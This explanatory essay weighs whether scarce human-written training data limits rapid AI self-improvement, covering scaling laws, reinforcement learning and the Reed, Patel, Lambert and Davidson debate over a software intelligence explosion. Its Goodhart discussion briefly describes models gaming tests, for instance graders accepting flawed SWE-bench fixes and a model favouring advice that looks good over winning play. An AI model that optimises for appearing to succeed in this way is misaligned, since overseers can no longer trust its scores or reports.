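# The limited supply of human-written training data as an objection to rapid AI self-improvement

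## How language models learn from human text, and what rapid self-improvement means

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns most of what it knows from text that people wrote. Many researchers think such systems could eventually take over AI research. Each generation would then help build a better one, and in some forecasts this loop carries AI far past human ability within months or a few years. The limited supply of human-written text is one of the more serious objections to those forecasts. A system that learns from human writing might stall once it has used up that writing, or once it has become as good as the writers.

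### Where human data enters training

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pre-training, the largest. A program cuts a huge body of text into tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each position in the text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly so that the token a person wrote gets a higher probability. After trillions of these predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict what comes next. People supply the text but don't have to label it.

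The result is a base model, which is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, says a base model "does not answer you. It continues you." If given a question, it may write more questions.

Post-training turns this predictor into something useful, and people contribute to it in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The objective hardly changes. In the formal statement given in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the model still learns to raise the probability of each next token, but only in the response, with the instruction as context. In preference tuning, people contribute judgements rather than text. They pick the better of two answers the model has written, and training moves the model towards the kind they pick.

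The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In the version most relevant here, a program called a verifier gives the reward after checking whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or software passes its tests. People still supply most of the problems and usually the verifier, but nobody has to write down, or even know, the steps that lead to a solution.

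Pre-training sets run to trillions of tokens, but later training stages can use far less. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models that were trained after pre-training on roughly 60 billion tokens of mixed instruction data, then in three passes of roughly 40 billion tokens each, mostly on coding tasks, and finally through RL with only verifiable rewards, which a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why another model's developers also used such rewards. Every problem in their RL set had an unambiguous check, so they did not need a second network trained to score answers, whose errors could have outweighed the useful signal. This method works only for tasks with clear right answers, and much of the dispute over self-improvement is about how many tasks have them.

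### How error falls with model size and data

Pre-training is the stage with the enormous appetite for text, and researchers can predict how large the appetite is. They measure a model's error by its loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss with a simple formula:

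$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since human text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last term is the loss added by having finite data. These two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, respectively, but more and more slowly.

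In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original constants were off because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. With these constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.075. If the amount of text stays fixed, making the model infinitely large removes only the size penalty. Halving the data penalty takes between six and seven times as much text.

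A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text, because training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. The split is best when shifting a little compute from one to the other gains nothing, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that, because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends very little on the budget and stays at about 20. Since compute grows as the product of model size and text, each grows as the square root of compute, and a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text.

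This compute-optimal rule replaced earlier advice that would have used up text much more slowly. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most new compute into model size, with only 1.8 times the data for ten times the compute. A hundredfold increase in compute would then require a little over three times the text instead of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the example above, on about the same compute as an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on a wide range of tests. The refitted formula explains this result by giving Gopher a data penalty of about 0.13 and a size penalty of 0.05.

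The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 on newer and more carefully filtered web text. That ratio stayed constant as compute rose, which is why the optimal amount of text still grows with the square root of compute. Developers also deliberately train on more text than the rule calls for, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, so the demand for text can be well above the compute-optimal amount.

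### Software progress and the feedback loop

Developers can improve a model either by using more chips and more text or by getting more out of the same chips. The second route is called software progress, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, defines as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Estimates of how fast the compute needed falls are very uncertain, but most are several-fold a year.

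So far human researchers have produced most of this progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens when AI systems can do all of the research. Better software would then let the same hardware run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they would improve the software further. If progress keeps accelerating while the hardware stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. But research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries are used up, which works against this acceleration.

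The returns parameter $r$ determines which force is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r = 2$, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency twice, making the software four times as efficient. At the threshold, $r = 1$, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At $r = 2$, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it sooner. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 21, 15 and 11. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

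Progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles. Eth and Davidson calculate that with $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling in one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Nobody knows $r$ well, and the estimates that Epoch AI surveys lie on both sides of 1.

The strong forecasts require more than one year of fast progress. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that their defenders usually envisage growth that stays faster than exponential until a machine is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He doubts that such growth would last. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in spending kept chips improving on schedule. He also cites a 1960 extrapolation in which world population reached infinity in 2026. These are general reasons to expect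 $r$ to be low, or to fall as the loop runs, and they would apply even if text were unlimited.

The data objection applies to the loop because the definitions above count better data as part of software. If past gains came largely from people finding, cleaning and writing better training data, then an $r$ estimated from those gains may not apply to a period when people have nothing more to add.

### How training data entered the argument

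The idea of an intelligence explosion predates language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and those would design better ones still. This argument depends only on skill at design and does not involve training data.

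Good expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. He thought it would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He did not think of the material for learning as scarce. A person, he wrote, cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of his day could store that many without much difficulty. He was impressed instead by the human ability to retrieve the right statement.

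Deep learning trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, so a new machine design now does little until someone trains it. Under the 2022 formula, even a brilliant designer with no new text still faces the data penalty. A better learning method could in principle lower the formula's constants, which describe one family of networks trained on one kind of text. People who expect an intelligence explosion are in effect assuming that automated researchers would find such methods before the shortage of text stopped them.

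"Data" also has several meanings, and a shortage in one sense does not imply a shortage in the others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. Data quantity means more of the kind of data a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles. Data quality means better examples of skills that the existing data already teaches, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. Data coverage means examples of knowledge and skills that are missing from the existing data. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one.

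### Three claims that people confuse

These distinctions divide the objection into three claims. Each needs different evidence, although the three often appear together, sometimes in the same sentence.

One argument, about quality, is that a system that learns by copying people will at best become as good as people. Pre-training seems to support this, since a predictor with the lowest possible loss, $E$, matches the patterns of human writing exactly, mistakes included. But a model of everyone's writing draws on far more than any one writer knows. The argument also applies only to the stages of training that imitate people. When a verifier assigns the reward, a solution better than any human one also earns it. Forethought accepts that there is a "human-quality ceiling", above which developers can no longer extract better data from human experts and have to construct it, but expects this to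 make progress harder rather than impossible.

The claim that the supply will run out is about quantity, and testing it is mostly a matter of comparing the number of tokens that exist with the growing number used in each year's training runs, to find when use will reach supply. The claim implies nothing about whether models will reach human level, because the text could run out while they were still much worse than people at research or after they had become better. Either more text or a training method that needs less of it would answer this objection.

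The claim that the needed data does not exist is about what the data covers, so more text of the usual kind would not solve the problem. Developers have plenty of computer code but, as Forethought notes, much less that demonstrates good research taste, the sense of which experiment is worth running. The gap could widen once AI systems start making discoveries of their own. Current models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. A technique that an AI system invented last week would have no such body of human work for models to learn from.

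Rebutting one claim does not necessarily rebut the others. Another hundred trillion tokens of ordinary web text would delay the point at which the supply runs out, but would not help a laboratory teach a model how good researchers choose their problems. A model that proved theorems better than every mathematician would refute the imitation claim for mathematics, where a program can check the proof, but would not show where to get training data for running a factory.

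## The case that missing human data will hold self-improvement back

The most developed version of the objection is about gaps in coverage, meaning skills that existing data does not show. Tom Reed (2026) makes it in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a chance of at least 60 percent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). Reed does not contest that forecast, but he disputes that a system able to do AI research will soon be able to do everything else. In the scenario AI 2027, for example, fully automated coding leads within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

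Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks an AI system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests, and people would mistake this for superintelligence until the system had to do real work.

### Skill needs practice

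Reed starts from the premise that AI systems get good at little besides what they practise. Their abilities are very uneven. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law, which would be odd if its skills all came from a single, improving general intelligence. Developers also seem to add skills one at a time, using RL environments, which are sets of tasks with built-in scoring. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed sees no reason why automating AI research would suddenly end this piecemeal work.

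Reed admits that RL may generalise better than this picture suggests, but says that if it did, the companies would have done more by now to demonstrate it. Forethought, which rejects his conclusion, agrees that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited. Another sceptic, Nathan Lambert, reports a counterexample from the Tülu 3 language models, which he helped to build. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he says that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved the models' mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that developers can't repeat at will. Practice at one skill can evidently help with another, so Reed's premise has to be that it usually doesn't help enough.

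### Text about a task and text that is the task

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. He guesses, for instance, that no company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. The usual reply is that today's models use data inefficiently and that better algorithms could learn far more from the same data. Reed answers that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, so even a thousandfold gain in data efficiency would not help.

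To support this, Reed imagines that the internet had never existed but developers had today's talent and computing power. He guesses that models' progress at programming would have been painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most tasks are in this position now.

People have written a great deal about business, war and politics, but Reed argues that most of it is description, commentary and advice, which doesn't record the steps of doing the task. Predicting every word of a politician's biography would not make a model able to win an election. Reed says Anthropic's model Claude writes well about Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice, but isn't great at playing it, because its training favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win. For most jobs, he says, current training resembles teaching the chess program AlphaZero from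 chess commentary instead of games.

Code is his main exception. A program is itself text, so a model that predicts the right program has done the task. This helps explain why models have improved faster at programming than at most other work.

The distinction explains a lot, but it is a matter of degree. Public code is mostly finished programs, with little record of how the programmers worked, yet models still learned from it. Reed concedes that code doesn't capture all of a software engineer's job, and he counts some legal, marketing and communications work as partial exceptions too. Much other office work also produces documents as part of the job. Dominion has fixed rules, so a computer could referee millions of practice games without any human record of play. If a task has even a little relevant data, or an easy way to score attempts, better data efficiency does help, and Reed's argument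 about tasks with no data doesn't apply.

### Why simulation might fail

Automated researchers could try to generate the missing practice themselves. Reed doubts this would work, partly because they couldn't tell whether they were succeeding. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software projects: the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A developer can therefore raise the score without producing more software that anyone would use. Programming has the best automatic checks of any field, so the problem should be worse elsewhere. Reed imagines a future Claude trying to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States, with only a presidential benchmark to go by. It couldn't find out whether a successor with a higher score would win more votes.

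His other, more speculative reason is that some information comes into existence only when people act. Nobody can look up how millions of customers will respond to a new product, because many of them don't know until they see it and its price. Reed associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek and credits Ludwig von Mises with making it first. A simulator would have to invent the customers' preferences, however intelligent it was. Reed compares the simulator to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his turns, but the other players make his plan useless within about five minutes.

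The argument from markets is strongest for business, politics and war, where success depends on what other people decide. It is weaker for chemistry or engineering, where a laboratory needs time to run experiments but doesn't need thousands of customers. It hardly applies to AI research, because AI companies can use their own computers to test whether a new training method produces a better model.

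Reed concludes that companies will get the data they need mainly by deploying models throughout the economy and persuading customers to share the resulting data. A company could instead build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He accepts that this may happen but says it would be slow and expensive, so the pace of progress would still depend on dealings with the real economy.

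### Laboratories are not sealed boxes

Reed credits earlier versions of this view to Herbie Bradley, who set them out in scattered Twitter posts and whose three-way division of data problems Forethought also uses. In the passage Reed quotes, Bradley objects to treating an AI laboratory as "a black box separate from the world" in which a superintelligent system can improve without depending on anything outside. Bradley also suggested to Reed that the work to be automated may keep changing. Once companies deploy AI systems, people rearrange their jobs around them, and the next task worth automating may be one that didn't exist when the developers collected their data. A single enormous data-gathering effort would then go out of date.

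In the essay, Reed mostly asks what would happen after AI research had been automated. He also told Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that missing data would slow the automation itself. AI research includes choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of parallel projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips they use. Much of the knowledge this work requires is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, described a similar shortage in his own work. He needs to hire experts in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited.

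This stronger claim is harder to defend. Researchers at an AI company work with the models they are training, so the company can record the researchers' work, ask them about it and test whether a model has learned to do it. Chipmaking is a better example for Reed, because it happens at other companies, which keep their methods secret.

### Patel's expert records

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, expects something similar because of how RL works. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he describes RL as using computing power to find good training examples, the attempts that a verifier accepts. This search finds nothing if the model never produces a correct solution, so developers have to start the model off with human work. Patel thinks they will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of people doing tasks)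 in every field and skill.

The companies that supply these records advertise for narrow skills. Patel found listings for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers and scoring guides and to explain their reasoning.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doesn't expect this approach to cover whole jobs. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work had included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and a working day contains a hundred such small judgements, many of which won't come up again. He argues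 that people are useful because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement.

Patel also argues that if the companies expected to soon have a model that learns on the job, they wouldn't pay so much to teach today's models to use Excel and web browsers. That inference is weak, since a company could profit from those skills now even if it expected a better learner to make the training obsolete in three years. His other evidence is that freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. Rivals can copy data by training on a leading model's answers, he says, but can't copy its internal design this way. Yet in his 2025 post he suggested that rivals keep up through poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering, all of which would spread algorithms as well as data.

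Patel nonetheless expects enormous change once models can keep learning after their initial training, which researchers call continual learning. In a June 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that even without systems rapidly building smarter successors, the world might see "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion" as AI systems spread through the economy and learned from different jobs. He later took up a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that these systems could bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would combine it. That model might then absorb far more work experience than a person can.

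Patel sees deployment as the driver of growth, while Reed mostly presents it as a limit on speed. Patel does expect the gains from deployment to have limits, since the first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely meet a problem the others had missed. In 2025 he also expected rivals to copy each advance in continual learning quickly enough to prevent a runaway lead. By August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he thought the advantage of being ahead would grow, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. On this view, companies would want to release their best models sooner, and pursuing an intelligence explosion hidden inside a data centre would be a poor strategy as well as a difficult one.

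### Lambert's brakes

Lambert shares the doubts about data but adds others that would apply even if data were unlimited. In his 2025 post, a response to AI 2027, he argues that most progress in AI methods depends on messy work with data. Researchers look through examples, develop intuitions about what a model lacks, and sometimes risk a large training run on a hunch. Automated researchers would be good at lowering a single number, such as the loss, but they couldn't work out what to try next from any single number. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, far exceeded people because it only had to deal with the game, while AI research has no such boundary.

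In a reply to the post, a reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely pointed out that the largest speed-ups in AI 2027 come from systems that beat humans at all of AI research, including the messy parts. Developers might train such systems by rewarding research ideas that turn out to improve a model, at least in small experiments. If that works, AI research has the kind of real feedback that Reed says is missing elsewhere. Lambert's point about messiness would then be a reason to expect automation to arrive later, but little evidence about the pace of progress afterwards.

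Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) has a brake that does bear on the later pace. Lambert thinks that adding more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will bring less and less benefit. A researcher can direct three or four of them well, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction $p$ of a job can be divided among $n$ workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

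$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If 90 percent of research could be divided in this way, 30 agents would make it 7.7 times as fast, and 10,000 would make it only 10 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the real fraction, which Lambert doesn't estimate. More capable agents might also get through the indivisible part faster, which the formula leaves out.

He also expects human politics to slow progress, because executives will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing. Because of these frictions, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He still thinks AI systems will automate engineering and basic model research, and he accepts that they could substitute for most remote workers.

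### From no data now to no quick way to learn

None of the three thinks the shortage will stop AI for good. Reed says that superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. He also invites readers to discount his argument because he would like it to be true. In December 2025 Patel expected human-like AI within a decade or two. They disagree with Clark and others about how fast AI will improve, and the argument has a gap on that point.

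A new employee usually starts with no record of how to do her particular job, and learns it in weeks or months from instructions, a few examples and her own mistakes. Today's lack of data therefore slows learning only for systems that need a lot of it. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person could enter a new field with almost no data and collect what it needed there. Reed would still be right that superintelligence depends on deployment, but the deployment might be brief. Forethought relies on this possibility in its reply, where it argues that a good learning method carries over to new fields even when a trained network does not.

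Reed answers the objection by saying that automated researchers couldn't develop such a learner in isolation, because they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which of two continual-learning methods is better. He says that evolution had such a set when it shaped human learning, but that a data centre does not.

Reed's answer makes unfamiliar tasks the scarce resource, rather than records of every job in the economy. Researchers comparing two learning methods need enough of these tasks to see which method picks up new ones faster. A company could hold back some of its games, programming problems, scientific datasets and internal research tasks for this test, but they might be too similar to show how a method would cope with a factory or a negotiation. Reed doesn't estimate how much variety is enough, so his answer shows that isolated researchers could choose the wrong method,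 but not that they probably would.

Patel largely accepts that a complete solution to continual learning would be decisive if it appeared suddenly. He expects it to arrive in stages, with human-level ability taking five to ten years from late 2025. He finds it very implausible that automated researchers who lack a child's ability to learn will speed this up by solving a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. But designers can build abilities they lack, as the programmers of the first superhuman chess machines did.

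To illustrate the possible delay, Reed asked Transformer's readers to imagine the chipmaker TSMC fitting every employee with a camera and having them narrate their work. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects obstacles like these to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

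## The case that data limits slow self-improvement without stopping it

The fullest reply to these arguments is Tom Davidson's article for Forethought, a research non-profit, published on 8 September 2026, the same article that divides data problems into quantity, quality and coverage. Davidson, who also co-wrote the 2025 analysis of the feedback loop, grants that missing data may delay the automation of AI research and will probably slow the software explosion after that, but he thinks the explosion would still accelerate. In November he defended this view again on a Forethought podcast, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

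Davidson expects AI progress to go through three overlapping phases. In the first, scaling, companies keep improving models roughly as they do today until AI matches people at AI research. The second is the software intelligence explosion. In the third, broad deployment, the resulting systems learn thousands of jobs from data about each job.

Davidson starts the explosion at what he calls AI-human parity, when a company's AI systems, working without human researchers, would make a year's worth of progress as quickly as its human researchers would without modern AI. Since people and AI systems have different strengths, the two together might then supply ten times as much research labour as the people alone. Davidson assumes that labour drives about half of research progress and computing power the rest, so ten times the labour would make software progress about three times as fast ($10^{0.5}$).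 He estimates that overall AI progress would go about twice as fast, and calls all these numbers very rough.

His conclusions for each phase and each kind of data are as follows:

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from scaling up pre-training | Already reduces those gains too | Could cause a significant delay if skills learned through RL generalise poorly |
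| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve above the level of the best human data | No human writing explains the techniques that AI invents |
| Broad deployment | Small need, if AI learns from as little data as people do | Such a learner could use messy data | Missing for most jobs at first, but quick to collect in competitive industries |

### The delay before the explosion

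Reed expects missing data to slow the automation of AI research itself, and Davidson largely concedes that it might. If RL keeps generalising poorly, a company may have to record its researchers' screens and build practice environments for most parts of a large and varied workflow. Davidson says this phase wasn't his focus, and he doesn't estimate how long it might take.

A company wouldn't have to fill every gap to reach parity, though, because people would carry on doing the work that AI had too little data to learn. Forethought suggests that even without people, AI systems could work around their weaknesses with constant testing and very long computation. This would slow them down, but their strengths elsewhere could make up for it.

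A recent study of research at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides some evidence of how far this phase has got. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That is close to Davidson's rough figure for parity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached it. Critics noted that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from METR's public report, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

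AI seems to have improved less at messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's benchmark trend implied. A lack of data about messy work would produce this pattern, but so would other weaknesses, such as losing track of a long task.

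### Why more data is not the engine

Training sets have grown enormously and can't keep growing at the same rate, let alone faster. Davidson replies that forecasts of a software explosion don't assume they will. These forecasts extrapolate software progress, which Forethought describes as getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Fixed hardware would rule out huge increases in data anyway. With the same chips and training time, a company that used a hundred times the text would have to make its model a hundred times smaller. A very fast explosion would probably require smaller training runs than today's, because new models would have to appear quickly.

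A sceptic might answer that past software improvements came from ever more experiments, which needed ever more data. Davidson accepts that the experiments needed more computing power, but points out that researchers can train on the same data in every experiment. This seems right for training data but less so for test problems. If researchers pick the best of ten thousand methods by their scores on one set of problems, the winner will come first partly because of luck or quirks of that set, which is the failure Reed predicts. Automated researchers would therefore need fresh test problems, though far fewer than the number of examples needed for a training run.

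Experiments also run into a limit that Davidson counts as a shortage of compute. Some improvements make a large difference only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, November 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient, but makes runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If software would have improved only half as fast with fixed compute, estimates of the returns parameter $r$ have to be halved, so an estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7, which is too low for acceleration. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

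### The human-quality ceiling

Data still matters to an intelligence explosion because software progress includes the gains from better data. Davidson thinks these gains could plausibly make up a large fraction of measured software progress, and says that if data becomes much harder to improve, his forecasts have been too aggressive.

His human-quality ceiling is roughly the best data that a company can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. An expert's step-by-step recording of how to design an experiment is at the ceiling, as is a practice environment where a model must rebuild complex real software. A good undergraduate's solutions are below it. So far companies have improved their data by moving towards the ceiling, for example by filtering out bad text and hiring better experts. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers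 about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once a model is better than such people at their own work, it can learn little from their demonstrations.

Once AI reaches the limit of what human-written data can teach it, it has to produce better data itself. A model might produce a better answer by spending a long time on a problem, and developers would then train the next model to give answers that good quickly. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It takes a lot of computing power, and in a software explosion the same limited supply of chips also has to run the experiments.

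Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can already set a problem that she can't solve and recognise a correct solution, so a model that solves it produces better data than she could. He expects a single slowdown, possibly a small one, when models pass the ceiling. He finds it plausible that software progress hasn't slowed in the many areas where companies have been getting close to the ceiling for some time. The faster improvement at Anthropic is consistent with this, but growth in compute could be hiding a slowdown. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, where checking is easiest, so it is weak evidence about research judgement.

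### The paradigm tax

AI's own discoveries would also make some of its training data less useful. Davidson expects AI at parity to be much faster and more knowledgeable than people, but still much worse at learning from little data. Forethought estimates that today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. In AI research, they can make up for this weakness because people have written so much about current methods. Much of that writing would be out of date once AI had replaced those methods.

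An intelligence explosion would probably produce techniques as important as the Transformer. It might also produce better programming languages and new ways of organising research, which would make practice environments built around today's software less useful. Davidson thinks AI could match people at today's research, speed it up for a while, and then fall behind them again at working with the techniques it had invented. He calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

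To teach the next model about a discovery, AI could write it up and add the write-up to the training data. A person might need only a few good papers, but current models would need a large and varied set of examples, which AI would have to generate. Davidson notes that synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model, is often less effective for training than human data. Companies could also work on training methods that need fewer examples. If a promising technique isn't worth teaching to models, companies will skip it, which also slows progress.

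Davidson writes in his summary that every new paradigm brings a similar tax, so each step takes longer than it otherwise would, though later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. In the body of the article, he says the tax disappears once models can learn new concepts without large amounts of human writing. The two descriptions are compatible if the tax recurs until companies find a better learning method, but then how much it slows progress depends heavily on how soon they find one.

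A commenter on Forethought's newsletter edition of the article sees a good chance that a real explosion is difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because researchers have to keep updating their judgement from little evidence as the field moves. Davidson expects training to become that efficient only late in the explosion. People could supply the judgement until then, but research would have to stay slow enough for them to follow. If the commenter is right, the tax could prevent acceleration for as long as AI remains an inefficient learner.

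Davidson expects the ceiling and the tax to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a guess, and it leaves out any delay before the explosion begins. It also depends on the assumption that progress would accelerate if data were no problem. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts this and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

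### Do learning methods transfer?

After an explosion in AI research, the resulting systems would still know little about most jobs. Reed thinks they would have to learn those jobs through long and expensive deployment. Davidson disagrees because he distinguishes a trained network from the learning method that produced it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. A Transformer trained on text can't label pictures, yet researchers have used the same design for images, sound and robot control. A physicist who can't practise medicine could have learned it with the same brain. Forethought concludes that an efficient learning method developed on digital tasks would very probably work on real jobs too.

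These examples show that a method can work in new fields, but not that it can learn from little data there, which Davidson's argument requires. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of practice games to learn Go, and a Transformer needs a great many pictures before it can label them well. Both methods are also famous partly because they transferred, and a fair test would include methods that did well in one field and poorly in others. Human learning is better evidence, since people learn from little data even in fields that didn't exist when their brains evolved.

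Davidson and Reed draw opposite lessons from human learning. Davidson says it evolved for hunting on the savanna, not for string theory, so a company that deliberately looks for learning that transfers widely should do better. Reed attributes the breadth of human learning to the variety of problems people faced as they evolved. Both could be right, since life on the savanna also involved making tools, raising children and dealing with rivals.

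Davidson proposes that researchers develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government computer systems. They would keep adjusting the method until it transferred well, with a few real-world tasks as a further check. This answers much of Reed's complaint that isolated researchers couldn't compare two learning methods, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for jobs unlike any software. Nobody can run the decisive test yet, because no AI system learns as efficiently as Davidson expects future systems to.

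Davidson's favoured routes to such a learner also blur the distinction between networks and methods. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, and says it is unclear how much its efficiency has improved so far. Patel has the same doubt in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Davidson is more confident about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its input while its parameters stay the same. The network acquires this learning method through training. Forethought calls this an in-between case and expects the network's ability to learn to carry over, even if its particular skills don't. That may be right, but Davidson's own premise that trained networks generalise badly is a reason to want evidence.

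If deep learning can't become efficient enough, Davidson expects many copies of automated researchers to search in parallel for a completely new approach. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms than at other research. Patel has similar doubts, but a commenter on his Dwarkesh essay argued that an inefficient system could still find an efficient method through a search that used a lot of resources. Forecasts measured in months depend heavily on how long that search takes.

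### Learning the rest of the economy

In the comments on Forethought's newsletter edition, there is also agreement that learning methods generalise further than trained networks, but more concern than Davidson has about collecting data in each field and fitting AI into organisations. Davidson thinks people could record enough of most jobs within months if everyone cooperated. He is less sure that companies would share their data, since an AI system trained on it might help their competitors.

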